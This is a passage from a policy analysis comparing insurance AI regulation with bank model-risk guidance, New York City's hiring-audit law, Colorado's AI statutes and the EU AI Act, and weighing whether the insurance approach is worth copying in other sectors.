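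The problem is worse in hiring. An employer that hires 10 of 200 applicants sees the work of only those 10, and a manager's opinion of that work may be biased. Most employers have no license that a regulator could revoke, and the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law usually investigates after someone complains. Legislatures can add duties, but a duty to give notice does not provide an examiner who can inspect the software. Since January 1, 2026, for example, Illinois employers have had to give notice about their use of AI and have been barred from using it to discriminate (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

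Many lenders and employers have better data on race than insurers do. Federal law requires many mortgage lenders to ask applicants for their race, and many large employers collect it from voluntary answers. A regulator could therefore run a test like Colorado's on mortgages without guessing anyone's race from a name and address. Lenders must also give specific reasons when they deny credit, which is more than the federal notice for insurance customers requires.

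### Four other designs

The insurance rules compete with several other ways to oversee AI. The table shows where each stood in December 2026.

| Design | Legal form | Who checks compliance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC model bulletin | Guidance, issued state by state | Insurance examiners | In 24 states and D.C. as of May |
| Bank guidance on model risk | Federal guidance | Bank examiners | Replaced in April by a narrower text |
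| New York City's Local Law 144 | City law | A consumer agency, mostly after complaints | In force since July 2023 |
| Colorado AI Act | State statute | Attorney general | Repealed before it took effect, with a replacement due on January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | EU regulation | National authorities | Duties for life and health insurance due on December 2, 2027 |

### Bank regulators' guidance on models

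The insurance AI program closely resembles a system that banks have used since April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk. Model risk is the danger that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The agencies expected banks to keep an inventory of their models, validate them and have people independent of the developers challenge them.

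Large banks built departments to review their models, but a review process can still approve a bad one. In early 2012, JPMorgan Chase's reviewers approved a new model for measuring the risk of a trading portfolio in London, and the measured risk fell by about half. The bank later found that a spreadsheet formula had divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the portfolio look less volatile than it was. The trades lost more than $6 billion. The model helped to hide the danger, though it was not the only cause of the losses.

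On April 17, 2026, the bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that failing to follow the new guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but the regulators plan to seek public comments on banks' use of these models. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models. The regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, a threshold that also appears in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

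A lending regulator who wanted to copy the insurance rules would therefore have less to start from than in 2025. The change also shows a general weakness of guidance, since the officials who issue it can withdraw it without a legislative vote. An insurance commissioner could withdraw the model bulletin in the same way, but only in their own state. Colorado would need a formal rulemaking to repeal its regulation.

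### New York City's bias audits for hiring

Under Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor test the tools every year for differences by race and sex. The auditor calculates an adverse impact ratio for each group by comparing it with the most selected group. The employer must publish a summary and notify candidates, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool that shows large disparities.

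For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audit reports and 13 notices. The low numbers do not prove that the rest broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law covers a tool if, for example, the employer gives the tool's score more weight than any other criterion, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit.

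Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more. This may help explain why the published audits show favorable results. Across the 13 separate reports in *Null Compliance*, 96% of the impact ratios were above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

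In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits and found them for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They also show how missing data can make a tool look fairer than it is. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.8. But if it also rejects 20 applicants who did not state their sex, and all 20 are women, it has selected 40 of 120 women, or 33%, and the ratio falls to 0.67.

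The city's consumer agency was poorly prepared to enforce the law. It reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

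Colorado's insurance regulation avoids the worst of these problems. Insurers in the covered lines must attest even if they use no external consumer data, so the Division of Insurance can tell a company with nothing to report from one that has ignored the rule. New York City's law has the advantage that its audits were public, so Gerchick and colleagues could find the missing data. Nobody outside the Division can check Colorado insurers' reports in the same way.

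### Colorado's general AI law

Colorado's legislature also tried to regulate AI across many sectors. Its 2024 AI Act required companies that developed or used AI for important decisions to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also required annual impact assessments. The act was due to take effect in February 2026, but the legislature delayed it to June 30.

Colorado's original AI law never took effect. After xAI sued, a federal court blocked enforcement on April 27 while the case was pending (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the law that summer (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). The replacement that Governor Polis signed in May removes the duty of care (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*, 2026). It also drops the annual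 assessments but allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*).

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), requires a company to tell people that it uses automated technology in an important decision about them. If the outcome is adverse, the company has 30 days to explain the technology's role. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Lenders can rely on their existing federal notices if those contain the same information.

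The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law's first budget year, enough for an estimated 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is very little for a law that covers schools, employers, landlords, lenders and more. The department will have to rely mostly on complaints and companies' honesty, whereas an insurance department can usually bill the insurer for an examination.

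Like the 2024 act, the new law treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to SB21-169. This supports regulation by sector, but it leaves a gap. SB21-169 covers home insurance, but the Division's governance regulation does not, so a home insurer appears to owe neither the general law's duties on notice and human review nor the regulation's duties. The legislature gave the insurance commissioner the power to write rules on consumer notices, which could close the gap.

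The general law may also improve the oversight of vendors. From January 2027, a developer that sells a system for important decisions must describe its limitations and the categories of data used to train it, and tell customers about material updates. The exemption covers insurers and their affiliates but does not mention outside vendors. A Colorado insurer could therefore probably demand this information about an underwriting tool it buys, while the NAIC's bulletin only encourages insurers to seek such information through contracts. But the maker of a general-purpose language model would owe this information only if it had marketed, configured or sold the model for such decisions.

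### The EU's high-risk rules

The EU AI Act combines general rules with supervision by sector. It classes AI for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk, but not AI for auto or home insurance. Companies must document high-risk systems, manage their risks, keep logs and provide for human oversight. Financial supervisors will generally check that insurers comply. EIOPA (2025), the EU's insurance authority, points out that existing insurance law also applies to AI in insurance.

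These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation moved the date to December 2, 2027, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending regulation came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline. Nobody can yet say how the high-risk rules work for insurers in practice.

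Even the scope of the EU's rules is uncertain. EIOPA wants the EU to exclude generalized linear models under human supervision, as well as generalized additive models, which are slightly more flexible. The Actuarial Association of Europe (2026) agrees because these techniques are well established and transparent. EIOPA requested the exclusion in April 2026 and again in July, in its *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026). According to Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, the European Commission's guidelines on what counts as high-risk will decide the question for life and health pricing. Only a draft of those guidelines seems to be public.

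The NAIC, by contrast, counts GLMs in its Evaluation Tool. But reporting a GLM on an American questionnaire takes much less work than meeting all the EU's duties, so the case for an exemption is stronger in Europe.

Insurers that use high-risk systems for life and health insurance must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Commission method for EU-funded researchers that rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on a four-level scale, without averaging the results. Under such a method, a company cannot offset serious discrimination with good privacy protection. American insurers have no equivalent duty, since the bulletin covers violations of insurance law.

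### How one state's rule can spread

State insurance rules on cybersecurity followed a path that the AI rules might repeat. New York's regulation, which took effect on March 1, 2017, required banks, insurers and other companies licensed by the Department of Financial Services to keep a written security program, appoint a responsible officer, control their vendors and certify compliance every year. In October 2017, the NAIC adopted a model law that borrowed heavily from it, and the drafters noted that companies complying with New York's rule should also count as complying with the model law.

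Legislatures adopted the model law slowly. Three states had enacted it by the end of 2018, 11 by the end of 2020 and 18 by the end of 2021. Roughly half the states had a version by the end of 2024, seven years after the NAIC finished it. The US Treasury had urged states to act and said that Congress should step in if they did not achieve uniform rules within five years. The states missed that deadline, and Congress did not step in.

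The AI bulletin, which does not need legislative approval, spread much faster than the cybersecurity law. Twenty states and the District of Columbia issued it in its first year. Adoption then slowed at about half the states, a share the cybersecurity law took seven years to reach.

Cybersecurity rules have also spread beyond insurance. When the Federal Trade Commission rewrote its data security rule in 2021, it drew on New York's regulation and the NAIC's model law. The federal rule applies to mortgage brokers, car dealers that arrange loans and other financial companies that are not banks. Requirements for written programs, responsible officers and vendor controls can therefore move from insurance to other sectors.

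The precedent is less encouraging for fairness tests. A company usually suffers a loss itself when its customer records are stolen, so it shares the regulator's aim of preventing breaches, but a company that profits from a proxy in its pricing model does not share the aim of removing it. States also disagree about what counts as unfair discrimination, while they mostly agree on what a data breach is. No state besides Colorado appears to have enacted a statute like SB21-169, and the NAIC left the statute's main requirement, a test for disparities, out of its bulletin.

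New York's record also suggests that enforcement can come years after a rule takes effect. The department filed its first charges under the cybersecurity regulation in July 2020, more than three years after the regulation took effect. In November 2024, GEICO and Travelers agreed to pay a total of $11.3 million after hackers stole drivers' data, in part through online quoting tools. Colorado's AI regulation for life insurers reached its third anniversary only in November 2026, so the lack of public penalties under it is not yet unusual.

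### The debate over an AI model law

The NAIC has considered following the bulletin with a model law. In November 2025, Peter Kochenburger, a law professor who represents consumers at the NAIC, expressed concern that the subject was not on the next meeting's agenda. He said leaving it out would delay specific rights for consumers, particularly the right to review and correct the information insurers use, according to minutes in the NAIC's *2025 Fall National Meeting* (2025).

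David Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association replied that the industry was united in the view that no model law was needed, and that it preferred further guidance. Michael Humphreys, Pennsylvania's commissioner, said regulators had not decided how to proceed. He wanted to poll NAIC members on consumer protections such as disclosure, and said the pilot of the Evaluation Tool could reveal gaps that a model law might fill. The NAIC does not seem to have announced a decision since.

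The industry has a reasonable case on governance. Insurers in about half the states already have a bulletin describing the governance program they should keep, and a law with the same content would take years to pass and be harder to revise as the technology changes. But a bulletin cannot give customers a new right to see or correct their data, so more guidance would not address Kochenburger's complaint.

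A short model law limited to access, correction and reasons for adverse decisions would deal with that complaint and leave governance in the bulletin. If enough states passed it, it would also give vendors one national standard for correcting data, but the cybersecurity precedent suggests that many states would not pass it for several years. The National Council of Insurance Legislators has been working on its own model act on AI, so legislators may end up choosing between two texts.

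### Whether paperwork has changed a model or a price

No published study seems to show that requiring insurers to keep an AI program, an inventory or test records has changed their models or their customers' premiums. Cole and colleagues conclude that state guidelines and laws "should ultimately serve to protect consumers", but this is a prediction. *Null Compliance* argues that researchers cannot tell whether New York City's law on automated hiring tools has reduced or increased discrimination, because they cannot identify which employers use the tools.

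Requiring documentation and sign-off could plausibly change how companies build and test models. An analyst who has to write down why a variable is in a model may find no good reason and remove it, and an officer who has to sign a report may ask for a test that nobody had run. Regulation can also influence whether companies use AI at all. Cole and colleagues report that some homeowners insurers in the NAIC's survey said they were not using AI because they were waiting for guidance from regulators.

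By contrast, researchers have measured the effects of banning a variable. Washington's brief ban on credit-based pricing removed most of the link between credit and home insurance premiums while it lasted. Unlike a ban, which changes prices directly, a requirement to keep documentation works only if someone inside or outside the company acts on what the documents show.

Researchers could test the effect of Colorado's governance regulation by comparing auto insurers, which it has covered since October 2025, with home insurers, which it does not yet cover. They could collect both groups' rate filings from before and after that date and count how often insurers dropped or weakened a factor based on external data. If auto insurers did so more often than home insurers in Colorado, and the same difference did not appear in neighboring states, the regulation would be a likely cause. The study could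 not cover life insurers, whose underwriting models do not appear in rate filings.

### Arguments for and against copying the system

Supporters of the insurance model can point to how quickly regulators acted. Insurance commissioners did not have to create an agency or define a new offense, so many had issued guidance before the EU's high-risk rules or Colorado's general AI law applied to anyone. Commissioners can also adapt the rules to each type of insurance. Colorado counts telematics as external data for auto insurers but does not count medical records as external data for health insurers, and such distinctions would be hard to make in a general AI law.

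This advantage depends on the sector. A banking regulator could issue an equivalent text in months and check compliance during its ordinary examinations. A labor department could issue the same text but has no such examinations, so the results would probably resemble New York City's.

Even where examiners exist, companies may comply on paper without controlling their models well. JPMorgan had a validation process but still approved a faulty model. Insurance examiners can reduce this risk by testing a sample of real decisions, but that takes time and skilled staff. According to Hilton, regulators and industry representatives told the NAIC in April 2026 that carrying out the bulletin would require more people and training.

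Confidentiality is easier to fix. A regulator in another sector could keep individual models secret and still publish totals. New York City's law went further and named each employer, which gave employers with bad results a reason not to publish. Totals would avoid that problem if every company had to report to the regulator.

Uneven adoption matters less for a sector with a national regulator. The 22-year-old driver has different rights in Colorado and Florida because states regulate insurance, while a federal banking rule would apply to national banks in both. But a national regulator can remove a rule everywhere at once, as the bank regulators largely did with their 2011 guidance.

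The insurance rules also focus on harms that insurance law already recognizes, above all unfair discrimination. The bulletin covers inaccurate and arbitrary decisions too, but most of the detailed tests and legal disputes concern race. That focus suits lending and hiring, where discrimination is a central concern. It would suit hospitals and power companies less well, because their AI systems could injure people without treating any group worse than another.

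The rules are also not much of a template for AI agents, because the Evaluation Tool's questions about individual models do not cover an agent's permissions or action logs. Eric Ellsworth of Consumers' Checkbook has asked for a clear procedure for returning control to a person when a system cannot handle a case, and warned that consumers may otherwise face a "nobody's home problem". Regulators in any sector could require such a procedure.
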